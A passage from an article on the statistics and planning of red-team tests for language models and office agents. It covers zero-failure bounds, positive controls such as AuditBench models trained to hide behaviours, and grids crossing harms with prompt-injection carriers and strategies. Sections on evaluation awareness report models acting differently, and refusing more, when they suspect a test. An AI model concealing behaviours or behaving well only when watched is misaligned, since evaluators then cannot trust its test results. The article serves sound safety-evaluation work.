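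The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when no cell has a failure. A team that decides in advance to make a claim only in that case can use the 13.9% bound for every cell, because a system with even one cell at a 13.9% failure rate would pass the whole set at most 5% of the time. After a single failure in any cell, the team can no longer make that claim and needs the correction for the cells that had no failures.

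Neither bound covers a cell that the team didn't test. Extending a clean result to an untested cell requires an assumption linking the two, and that assumption can be badly wrong. In Derner and Batistič's tests, for example, adding the separate effects of language and medium would have greatly underestimated GPT-4.1 mini's ASR for Valencian images.

### How far a clean result should change the odds

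An upper bound doesn't tell a team how much more confident it should be that a system is safe. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates this by comparing two hypotheses: the system has an unsafe harm rate $p_u$, or it has a lower, acceptable rate $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, with the acceptable failure rate set at half the unsafe rate. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.07, and a 50% prior chance that the system is unsafe falls to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77 and the chance falls only to 44%, because even an unsafe system would probably have passed.

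The table gives the number of clean, independent prompts Kaur calculates for each reduction in the odds, again with the acceptable rate set at half the unsafe rate.

| Reduction in the odds | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far a decision-maker needs to reduce the odds that a system is unsafe depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts at even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs a 100-fold reduction.

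If nobody can afford more than $N_{\max}$ prompts, some harm rates are too low for any clean benchmark to provide the required evidence. That limit is approximately

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

where $\tau$ is the likelihood ratio required and $r$ is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe one. With 100,000 prompts and $r=0.5$, even halving the odds requires an unsafe rate of at least 0.0014%, or about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

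The mathematics is sound, but the limit depends on the inputs. A large developer might be able to run a million prompts, which would lower the limit tenfold. If the acceptable rate were 90% of the unsafe one instead of half, the limit would rise fivefold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk falls below the limit, since the true rates are mostly unmeasured. The rate also depends on the scoring rule, because a judge that flags borderline replies will count more replies as harmful than one that flags only complete instructions.

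Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the unsafe system would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so one failure is closer to what the acceptable system would do. The failure still matters because, as Kaur points out, a reproduced failure shows that the system can produce the harm, and no number of clean runs can rule out that possibility.

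### Tests that separate unsafe systems from safe ones

The same calculation works for any kind of red-teaming. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a test succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After $n$ independent clean trials,

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

How informative a test is depends on the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$, the probabilities that it breaks an unsafe system and an acceptable one. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers in which an expert campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign then cuts the odds that the system is unsafe ninefold, whereas a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same at an unsafe rate of 0.1%. If the campaign breaks 85% of acceptable systems, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third. If it breaks 90% of both, a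 clean result doesn't change the odds. The ASR on unsafe systems is 90% in every case, so a high ASR alone doesn't make a test informative.

To estimate $q_1$, a team needs a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect the weakness. Grok 4.5 served as a partial positive control in FAR.AI's search, though its weaknesses may be easier to find than any left in Claude Fable 5.

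Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models as positive controls. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then not to admit it. An investigator agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. Even if the agent never raised a false alarm, one clean audit with ordinary chat would only reduce the odds of a hidden behaviour to about 65% of their previous value.

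These averages hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the agent detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor, it detected them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. A detection rate measured on one weakness therefore does not reliably predict the rate for another, and the same probably applies to different cells of a red-team plan. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were also easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations. A weakness that arises by accident could be harder to find than one trained in by either method.

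The rate $q_0$ is harder to measure because it requires a system known to be acceptable. A team can at least check its scoring on harmless requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, did this and found that its jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to harmless plain-text prompts, because it counted almost anything other than a refusal as a jailbreak. The study's refusal judge made an error that is harder to notice. It scored replies as refusals when the model had only repeated the encoded text. This error can make a model that can't interpret the encoded prompts look safe, and the paper notes that people rarely look for a bug when a test finds no successful attacks.

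Missed failures also weaken the zero-failure bound. If a judge misses a quarter of them, the bound from 20 clean runs rises from 13.9% to 18.5%.

The team also has to count its trials correctly. In an adaptive campaign, each prompt depends on the earlier answers, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. By the zero-failure formula, one clean campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. This doesn't contradict the ninefold reduction in the earlier example, because that result also relied on knowing that the campaign breaks most unsafe systems. Without a positive control, a single clean campaign is weak evidence, however many prompts it contained.

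### Runs that resemble one another

Prompts in a fixed benchmark may not be independent either, because authors often write many variants of one template. A model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others, so each extra variant adds less information than a new prompt would. The standard correction is the design effect,

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of runs in a group and $\rho$ measures how alike results are within a group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 variants per template and $\rho=0.1$, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

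The true value of $\rho$ can be much higher than 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and measured $\rho$ at 0.258. Its 2,400 answers gave only as much statistical precision as 407 independent ones. On *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule, $\rho$ was about 0.9. Correcting for this widened the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 points. With the correction, none of the four closest pairs of leading models differed by a statistically significant amount.

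Neither of these is a safety test. Kaur checked nine public documents about frontier models, and none reported how correlated the results were. Suppose a red team fills a cell with four prompts, runs each five times, and has the same correlation, $\rho = 0.258$. The design effect is about 2, so the 20 runs are worth roughly 10 independent runs. Kaur advises against putting that effective number into the exact formula and recommends a beta-binomial model, which includes the correlation directly. For 20 clean runs, that model raises the upper bound from 13.9% to about 21%.

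Repeating the same four prompts more often would help only a little. However many times a team repeats a prompt, the runs provide no more information than $1/\rho$ independent runs. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives this limit for repeated ratings by language models. With $\rho=0.258$, four prompts can't provide more information than about 15 independent runs. Asking the same judge to rate a run again helps even less. On one benchmark in that study, ten ratings of an item by the same model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

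Some repetition is still worthwhile, because one reply can misrepresent how a model usually handles a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts, and agreement rose to 95% with three replies. Testers still need new prompts to learn about the rest of the cell, since repetition only improves the verdict on the prompt being repeated.

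Kaur's example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how the unit of analysis can obscure a result. Of 328 held-out prompts, four drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is the rate that matters most to users.

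### Comparing success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs) between systems or attacks. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing. The second is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 did not meet the first condition. One method varied the model's sampling settings and had an ASR of 89%, while the other added machine-optimised text and had an ASR of 31%. But the first method generated 392 replies to each prompt and submitted the most promising one for scoring, while the second generated only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be harmful. The 58-point gap may therefore come from the number of attempts.

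Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak and on a setting that makes replies highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give good reason to doubt that the sophisticated methods added much.

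Many of the 160 prompts weren't clearly harmful, which violates the second condition. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A high ASR on such prompts may reflect reasonable answers.

Judges can also make equally safe systems look different. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected ASR is

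$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\,\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Take two systems with a true rate of 50%. On the first, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of safe replies, so the ASR comes out at 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the ASR is 60%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, so its overall accuracy gives no warning.

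Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. The same reasoning applies to carriers, since a judge might easily score chat replies more accurately than long records of an agent's actions.

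### From tests to real use

A clean result applies to the kind of requests the team tested, and real requests may differ. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 with one another but 0.057 and 0.055 with the user queries.

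This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, but they were never meant to, since they are sets of harmful requests. Comparing them with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. The comparison with ordinary traffic also uses only text typed into a chat, so it can't show whether benchmarks resemble the files and web pages that agents read.

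Models may also be able to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked inside six open-weight models for a signal that they were being tested. In each model's best layer, the signal ranked a random benchmark prompt above a random real user message more than 70% of the time, though it may partly reflect differences in topic or style. The models rarely mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of it. A team that only searches transcripts for such remarks could therefore miss a model that recognises the test.

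Models tend to refuse more often when they recognise a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because the model often suspected they were tests. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, and 79.8% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its limits. The gap is still large when every prompt counts equally (38.8% against 73.6%). This correlation doesn't show that recognising a test causes refusal, because the features that make a request look like a safety test may also make it look harmful. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about testing into the model's reasoning, but the paper contradicts itself on whether this raised or lowered compliance.

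*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, provides causal evidence for a different behaviour. It added a note to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, and this reduced the measured bias in almost all the models.

For refusal, the causal evidence is harder to interpret. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. This may mean that the model behaves well because it suspects a test, but suppressing awareness can also weaken refusal directly, as Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. When they suppressed 5,000 neurons associated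 with remarks about testing in the open model QwQ-32B, refusals fell even in runs that contained no such remarks. The missing remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The same neurons carry part of the refusal signal, and preserving that part restored about half of the lost refusals. A model altered in this way may therefore refuse less than the unaltered model would in real use.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in real use. After they eliminated every detected remark about testing from one model's reasoning, a 7.0% gap in coding style remained. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3%.

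Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for a plan built from cells because it may vary from one cell to another. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that it depends on how plausible the task is. A model might treat an invoice with a planted instruction as ordinary work but recognize a contrived web page as a test. The web page would then look like the safer carrier only because the model recognized the test.

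A model's awareness of being tested also limits what a larger test can show. Kaur notes that if a model changes its behaviour when it detects a test, a detection rate measured on a positive control will overstate the test's power against that model. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of recognising that the whole exercise is a test and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 20% chance of a completely clean result, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2. However many runs or cells the team added, clean results could cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of five at most. Nobody knows the right figure for a given model. Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

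## How to plan tests that cover each harm

No plan can remove these limits, but a red team that writes its plan before testing can at least show which cells it covered and what would have counted as a failure. The steps are the same for a chat model and an agent:

1. State the threat model.
2. Define each harm by a signal that a scorer can observe.
3. List every carrier the product accepts.
4. Choose families of elicitation strategy.
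5. Strike out impossible cells and record why.
6. Select the cells to run.
7. Build matched variants, each with a harmless counterpart.
8. Check in every run that the system met the harmful content.
9. Repeat the runs.
10. Report every cell, including the untested ones.

### Threat models and unsafe signals

A threat model specifies who is attacking, what they can reach, what they know and how long they can keep trying. For example, a company that gives its staff an office agent could face indirect injection from a stranger who can only email the company, and direct misuse by an employee with a login. These threats need separate plans because they call for different responses. If the stranger can see how the agent responds and write again, fixed test cases will probably understate the risk.

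UK AISI starts its five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards similarly. It recommends that developers turn broad statements, such as a usage policy's ban on malicious cyber attacks, into explicit requirements for their safeguards. Without explicit requirements, two testers could read the same reply and disagree about whether the system had failed.

For an agent, the unsafe signal can be a line in a log, such as an outgoing email that contains the confidential file. The team has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as unsafe, and it should apply the same rule to every harm it wants to compare. For a chat model, the signal is usually a judgement about text, which is harder to define precisely. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of 500 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, gives each prompt its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions. If two scorers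 disagree, the team can see which question they answered differently.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* similarly recommends separate pass-or-fail scores. It also recommends cases at several levels of severity, with a rubric that shows which are worse. Both ideas apply to red-teaming, because the results should distinguish a cell that yields vague encouragement from one that yields a usable plan.

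A test plan that includes self-harm needs an unsafe signal for cold refusals as well as for dangerous answers, so the signal can't simply be the absence of a refusal. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) treats a safety evaluation as a check on whether the model "did the right thing" with a given input. When a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure", according to a passage Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

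Even a detailed rubric can be wrong. Some of Anthropic's safeguard scores fell with its newest models, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspects that the model was often right and the rubric mistaken. A team can check for this with little effort by reading the failed transcripts before reporting them.

### Carriers and strategy families

The list of carriers should come from the product, not from a benchmark. As a useful starting point, *SoK* summarizes the channels that models read and how much authority vendors assign to each. Besides the user's message, these include tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from subagents, tool descriptions, automatically extracted memory, and text quoted inside a user's message. Testers can easily overlook quoted text because it arrives through a trusted channel, but vendors give it no authority of its own.

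The conversation history can also be a carrier. Timm and colleagues include it among the input layers that an attack can alter, since an attacker may be able to invent earlier turns in which the model appears to have complied. Attackers can often do this through a programming interface but usually can't in an ordinary chat window. The list of carriers therefore depends on the threat model and can differ between two products built on the same model.

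Each entry point may accept several media and languages. Anthropic suggests including audio, documents and images where the risk arises through them, and varying slang, coded terms and cultural norms by region. It also warns against testing through an API when the claim is about a consumer chatbot. The API may lack the chatbot's filters, memory or standing instructions, any of which could change the result.

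For strategies, a team needs families that differ in how they work, or it may write ten versions of one idea. The PIAtlas taxonomy, which *SoK* introduces, sorts injected text by the part that subverts the model:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how legible it is to inspection
- the reason it gives to comply
- the situation it sets up, such as a world or a role
- the form of response it requires

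The taxonomy separates delivery, the attacker's goal and the search method, so it fits fairly well beside a list of carriers and a list of harms. However, PIAtlas treats a fictional situation as part of how the attack works, while a plan that counts framings as carriers would list some fiction as a carrier. The team needs a convention for this, and either choice works if the team records each feature only once.

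Damianakis and Psounis, who built PIAtlas, also merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled thousands of them. Most attacks combined several techniques from only a few of the six classes. Widely used agent benchmarks left parts of the taxonomy untested, and the adaptive attackers in one public competition favoured classes that those benchmarks undersample. A team that takes its strategies from a benchmark will probably have the same gaps in its own tests.

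Attackers may favour strategies that don't work, though. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to that competition and another like it achieved their objective. PIAtlas also presents its six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. It covers only prompt injection, which leaves out direct misuse, where a user simply asks a chat model for something harmful. To cover that, a team has to add families from jailbreak research.

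One strategy family should be the plain request with no pressure, because direct requests sometimes beat every elaborate strategy in AgentHazard's results. Without this baseline, a team can't tell whether a strategy weakened the system or the system would have complied anyway.

### Striking out cells

Some combinations can't occur. For example, no attack can arrive as speech if the product doesn't accept audio. Others are only unlikely, or too awkward for the team to build. These belong in a separate category because an attacker may still find them.

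The distinction between impossible and far-fetched cells affects the coverage figure. A team that runs 36 of 180 cells has covered 20%. If it strikes out 30 cells because they seem far-fetched, its coverage rises to 24% without any extra tests. The team should remove only impossible cells from the denominator and record why each one is impossible. An impossible cell can become possible later if the developer adds memory or a browser.

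### Ways to select cells

Running every combination is the simplest approach. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, called HARM. Automated red-teaming at the time mostly started with a short list of harmful requests and looked for attacks that worked on them. HARM instead worked from the top down, dividing eight broad risks into 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 specific descriptors. It crossed the risks with six styles of question, including direct questions, role play and false premises. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote about 128,000 questions, and the program kept adjusting its sampling to spread the questions evenly across the taxonomy.

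The breadth proved useful when six open models answered 24,250 of the questions. Llama-2-7B-Chat looked much safer than Zephyr-7B-beta, scoring 86.9 to 75.5 overall on a 100-point scale and 96.5 to 65.7 on crime. But Zephyr scored higher on misinformation, 84.3 to 79.3, which a team testing only criminal requests would have missed. The exact numbers no longer matter much, because one GPT-3.5 judge scored all the answers and the models are long obsolete.

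HARM also shows the limits of an exhaustive grid. The researchers took the descriptors for bias from an existing list and had GPT-4 produce the rest by analogy, so a risk that GPT-4 didn't list got no tests. An even spread also favors risks with more descriptors. If every descriptor gets the same number of questions, a risk with 500 descriptors gets five times as many as a risk with 100, regardless of severity. Because the initial grid used only questions typed into a chat, it combined harms with strategies but left out most carriers.

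A pairwise covering design needs fewer tests than running every combination. It tests each harm with each carrier, each harm with each strategy, and each carrier with each strategy at least once. NIST has long promoted such combinatorial designs for software testing. Its researchers found that most of the software failures they studied depended on one or two settings, and progressively fewer depended on three or more.

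It is an open question whether AI systems fail in the same way. GPT-4.1 mini's weakness to Valencian text in images depended on combining that language with that medium, so a pairwise design would cover it. The ranking of AgentHazard's strategies changed with the harness, which is also an interaction between two features. Neither result rules out failures that require three features. Software also tends to fail every time the same settings are used, whereas a language model may fail once in ten runs, so a test that covers a pair can still miss the weakness.

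A team can instead weight cells by severity times likelihood, a rough measure of expected damage. Severity is a judgement, and the likelihood estimate is usually worse than a guess because published misuse passes through two filters before outsiders see it. If one harm is 100 times as bad as another but a hundredth as likely, the two get equal weight, and a tenfold error in either likelihood would give one ten times the weight of the other. Broad bands such as high, medium and low reflect this uncertainty better than precise scores. A minimum number of tests for every harm protects the plan when a likelihood estimate is badly wrong.

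Adaptive search, such as CART's search over its matrix of risks and capabilities, finds failures efficiently but can leave gaps in coverage, so it works better after testers have used a broader method to find where to start.

### A worked example

Suppose the office agent could cause five harms: leaking a confidential file, paying a false invoice, deleting records, sending a fraudulent email to a client, and giving an outsider access to an account. It has six entry points, and the team chooses six strategies, so there are $5\times6\times6=180$ cells.

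A pairwise design needs at least 36 tests because there are 36 pairs of carrier and strategy. A Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs exactly once in every row and column, achieves this minimum. The rows are carriers, the columns are strategies and the symbols are harms.

| Carrier | Plain request | Claimed authority | Urgency | Gradual escalation | Encoding | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
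| User's message | leak | payment | deletion | fraud | access | free |
| Uploaded file | payment | deletion | fraud | access | free | leak |
| Web page | deletion | fraud | access | free | leak | payment |
| External skill | fraud | access | free | leak | payment | deletion |
| Stored memory | access | free | leak | payment | deletion | fraud |
| Tool service | free | leak | payment | deletion | fraud | access |

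A six-by-six square needs six symbols, but there are only five harms, so the team can assign any harm to the six remaining places. The 36 tests cover all 96 pairs (36 carrier-strategy, 30 harm-carrier, and 30 harm-strategy). Choosing 36 cells at random would miss about 27 of those pairs on average. Starting from one baseline cell and changing one feature at a time would take 15 tests but cover only 31 pairs.

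The free places also help when the team has to rule out a combination. Suppose the square puts the payment harm in memory under gradual escalation, but the agent's memory stores only display preferences and can't carry a false invoice. The team can move the payment case to the free place in the same column, which is on a web page, and test another harm in memory. The design still covers every remaining pair in 36 tests.

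The square leaves most combinations of harm, carrier and strategy untested. Its 36 tests cover 20% of the 180 combinations, so if the team assigns the labels at random, the tests have an 80% chance of missing a failure that needs one specific combination. If five such failures are scattered over the grid, the chance of missing them all is still roughly one in three.

The square saves less than it seems to. Compare 180 runs spread over all the cells, one each, with 180 runs on the square, five per cell. Suppose one pair of carrier and strategy fails 30% of the time, whatever the harm. The full grid meets that pair once in each of five cells, and the square meets it five times in one cell. Either way the chance of at least one failure is

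$$1-0.7^5\approx83\%$$

If the weakness is confined to a single cell, the full grid finds it 30% of the time and the square $0.2\times83\%\approx17\%$ of the time. So if the team only had to limit the number of runs, it should always spread them over the whole grid.

The square saves time mainly on building the cases. Each cell needs an office task, an environment, a check for the unsafe signal and a harmless counterpart, while rewording a finished case takes little extra work. If a cell takes half a day to build, the square takes 18 working days and the full grid takes 90. The saving grows quickly with more features. Adding six languages would raise the full grid to 1,080 cells, but a pairwise design would need only about forty tests.

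### Breadth first, then depth

These trade-offs suggest testing in two stages. In the first, the team runs the square several times with different wordings and gives the free places to the most severe harms. In the second, it fills in every carrier and strategy for those harms and investigates any failures.

Suppose the team treats the leak and the payment as severe. If each harm gets three of the free places, the square will already have covered 18 of their 72 combined cells. The team tests the other 54 in the second stage, because an assumption borrowed from software is not a good enough reason to leave any triple untested when the harm is severe.

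A failure in the square does not show what caused it. If the agent deletes records when a web page contains a plain request to do so, the cause could be the harm, the carrier, the strategy or some combination. The team can investigate by changing one feature at a time, which gives 14 neighbouring cells: four with another harm, five with another carrier and five with another strategy. If the agent also fails with every other harm but not with other carriers or strategies, the cause is probably that pair of carrier and strategy. For two failures in the square, the team would build at most 28 more cells, bringing the total to at most 118.

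That is about two thirds of the full grid, so the plan saves only about a third of the building work in an example this small. With three or four severe harms it would save almost nothing, and the team might as well build all 180. Two stages make more sense for a larger grid, or when only one or two harms are severe.

The team should rerun each failing cell and estimate its failure rate from the new runs alone. Some cells failed the first stage by bad luck, so including those results would overstate their failure rates. The team should also run about ten of the leftover cells, chosen at random. If several fail even though every pair they contain looked clean, the system has failures that depend on three features, and the pairwise screen has missed more than the team assumed.

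### Building and running the cases

Business Standard reports that Anthropic's November advice distinguishes observational tests of how a model behaves from causal tests of whether a particular change altered its behaviour. A coverage grid by itself is observational, so testers need matched variants within it to show that a carrier or strategy caused a difference.

Every harmful case also needs a harmless counterpart that looks as similar as possible. Each prompt in *FORTRESS* has a benign version. For planted instructions, one counterpart is the same document without the instruction, and another is a document with instructions the user asked the agent to follow, such as a recipe. An agent that refuses to read any web page would do well on the harmful cases but fail all the harmless ones.

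The logs should record whether the agent opened the page or loaded the memory. Opening a file doesn't prove that the model read all of it, so the team can place a harmless fact beside the harmful content and ask for that fact in the task. If the fact appears in the agent's report, the agent very likely read that part of the file. A run is inconclusive unless the team can confirm that the agent encountered the harmful content. If most runs in a cell are inconclusive, the results reflect how the agent browses rather than how well it resists that content.

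Conversations are harder to match because two with the same opening can go in different directions, and a longer one gives the model more chances to fail. To compare cells, the team should at least fix the number of turns and repeat each conversation several times. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and Anthropic counts the tested model as failing if any reply is inappropriate. In one example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, so a test of single replies would miss the problem.

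As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests a total of at least 100 distinct items for a complex multi-turn evaluation and 1,000 for a simple single-turn one. Over 180 cells, 1,000 items average between five and six per cell, and 100 items leave at least 80 cells empty. A team that wants to make claims about individual cells therefore has to apply the sample-size formulas to each cell or make claims about fewer cells.

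The same guidance recommends checking automated graders against human experts, grading with a different model from the one under test, and reading some transcripts by hand. In a cell-based plan, these checks should cover every carrier.

Tests should also compare results with and without the safeguards outside the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that results from only before or only after mitigation can mislead policymakers. The results before mitigation show what the model would do if someone removed or bypassed its safeguards, and the results after show what users encounter. Running every cell both ways would double the work, but running just the weak cells both ways would show whether the model or a classifier needs fixing.

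Tests without safeguards carry their own risks, especially when agents can act outside the test. Ryan reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic hardened its test environments, temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed it. The office-agent tests should likewise use invented clients, dummy bank accounts and a closed network, because causing the harm being tested for is a more basic failure than missing a cell.

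### Reporting each cell

Cisco's proposal to publish success rates by strategy family would improve on a single average, but it would still combine results across carriers and harms. A fuller report has a line for each combination of harm, carrier and strategy family. The figures in this table are invented.

| Cell | Runs | Confirmed contact | Unsafe | Harmless counterpart failed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
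| Leak, tool service, claimed authority | 20 | 18 | 3 | 1 of 20 | tested, weak |
| Fraud, external skill, plain request | 20 | 19 | 0 | 9 of 20 | tested, no failures |
| Access, web page, urgency | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 of 20 | inconclusive |
| Deletion, uploaded file, encoding | 0 | 0 | none | none | untested, not selected |
| Payment, stored memory, all strategies | 0 | 0 | none | none | impossible, memory stores only display preferences |

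Four of these lines show no failures, but for very different reasons. The access cell has only four useful runs, so it is almost untested. The fraud cell looks safe partly because the agent fails nearly half of the cell's harmless tasks, so it may simply be unable to use the skill.

A complete public table would also show attackers which weaknesses to try first. Timm and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by publishing abridged transcripts and sending the full ones privately to the affected companies. A red team could likewise publish which cells it tested and give the developer the details of the weak ones before anyone else. The public version should still show the untested cells, because readers can't judge an overall score without them.

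### The objection from realistic threats

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that research on red-teaming language models has, as a whole, prioritised the wrong problems. They want testers to put clear product safety specifications ahead of abstract ethical principles, to model what real attackers might do, and to study the whole deployed system instead of the model alone.

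A grid can give unlikely attacks as much space as common ones. The square above gives equal space to a role-playing web page and a forged invoice in an uploaded file, although criminals send forged invoices every day and may never try a role-playing web page. A team can fill all 180 cells with contrived cases and still miss the route that an attacker would take. Reporting 100% coverage might then give false assurance.

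The procedure already starts with a threat model and the product's own carriers, and a specification is one of the best sources for an unsafe signal. The grid adds a record of what the team left out. A team that tests only realistic threats also chooses carriers and strategies, but nobody can see which ones it skipped.

Realism also depends on knowing the attackers, and red teams often don't. The proposal to alter the chikungunya virus reached Claude as a funding application, which hardly anyone would have called a typical attack. Attackers also change routes. If a developer secures the three most common ones, the fourth becomes more attractive, and a plan based on last year's incidents won't include it.

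The argument about whole systems is harder to answer, because a grid scores one attempt at a time and a deployed product can respond to a series of them. Wang and colleagues give the detection and banning of malicious users as an example. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, gets the attacker banned with probability $d$, and otherwise lets the attacker try again. The chance of a success before a ban is

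$$\frac{p}{p+d}$$

With $p=2\%$ and no bans, a patient attacker will eventually succeed. With $d=10\%$, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%, although the rate in each cell of the grid would stay the same. A team that reported only the cells would overstate the danger from this attacker. But the lower chance depends on bans lasting, and the developer behind the chikungunya platform was back within days.

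Testing whole systems also has a drawback. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, as saying that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of a test. This limitation counts against a handful of realistic scenarios as much as against a contrived grid.

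How much breadth a team needs depends on how well it knows its attackers. A company with years of fraud reports can put most of its effort into the routes that criminals already use. A company that has just given an agent access to email and a browser has no such history, so it can reasonably run a quick screen of every pair until it does. Both should test severe harms on plausible routes most deeply, as Wang and colleagues would want.

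### What developers and public bodies recommend

There is no agreed standard for such a plan. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It finds this gap even in biology, where developers have made some of their greatest efforts. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but NPR notes that outside evaluators still have no uniform rules to follow.

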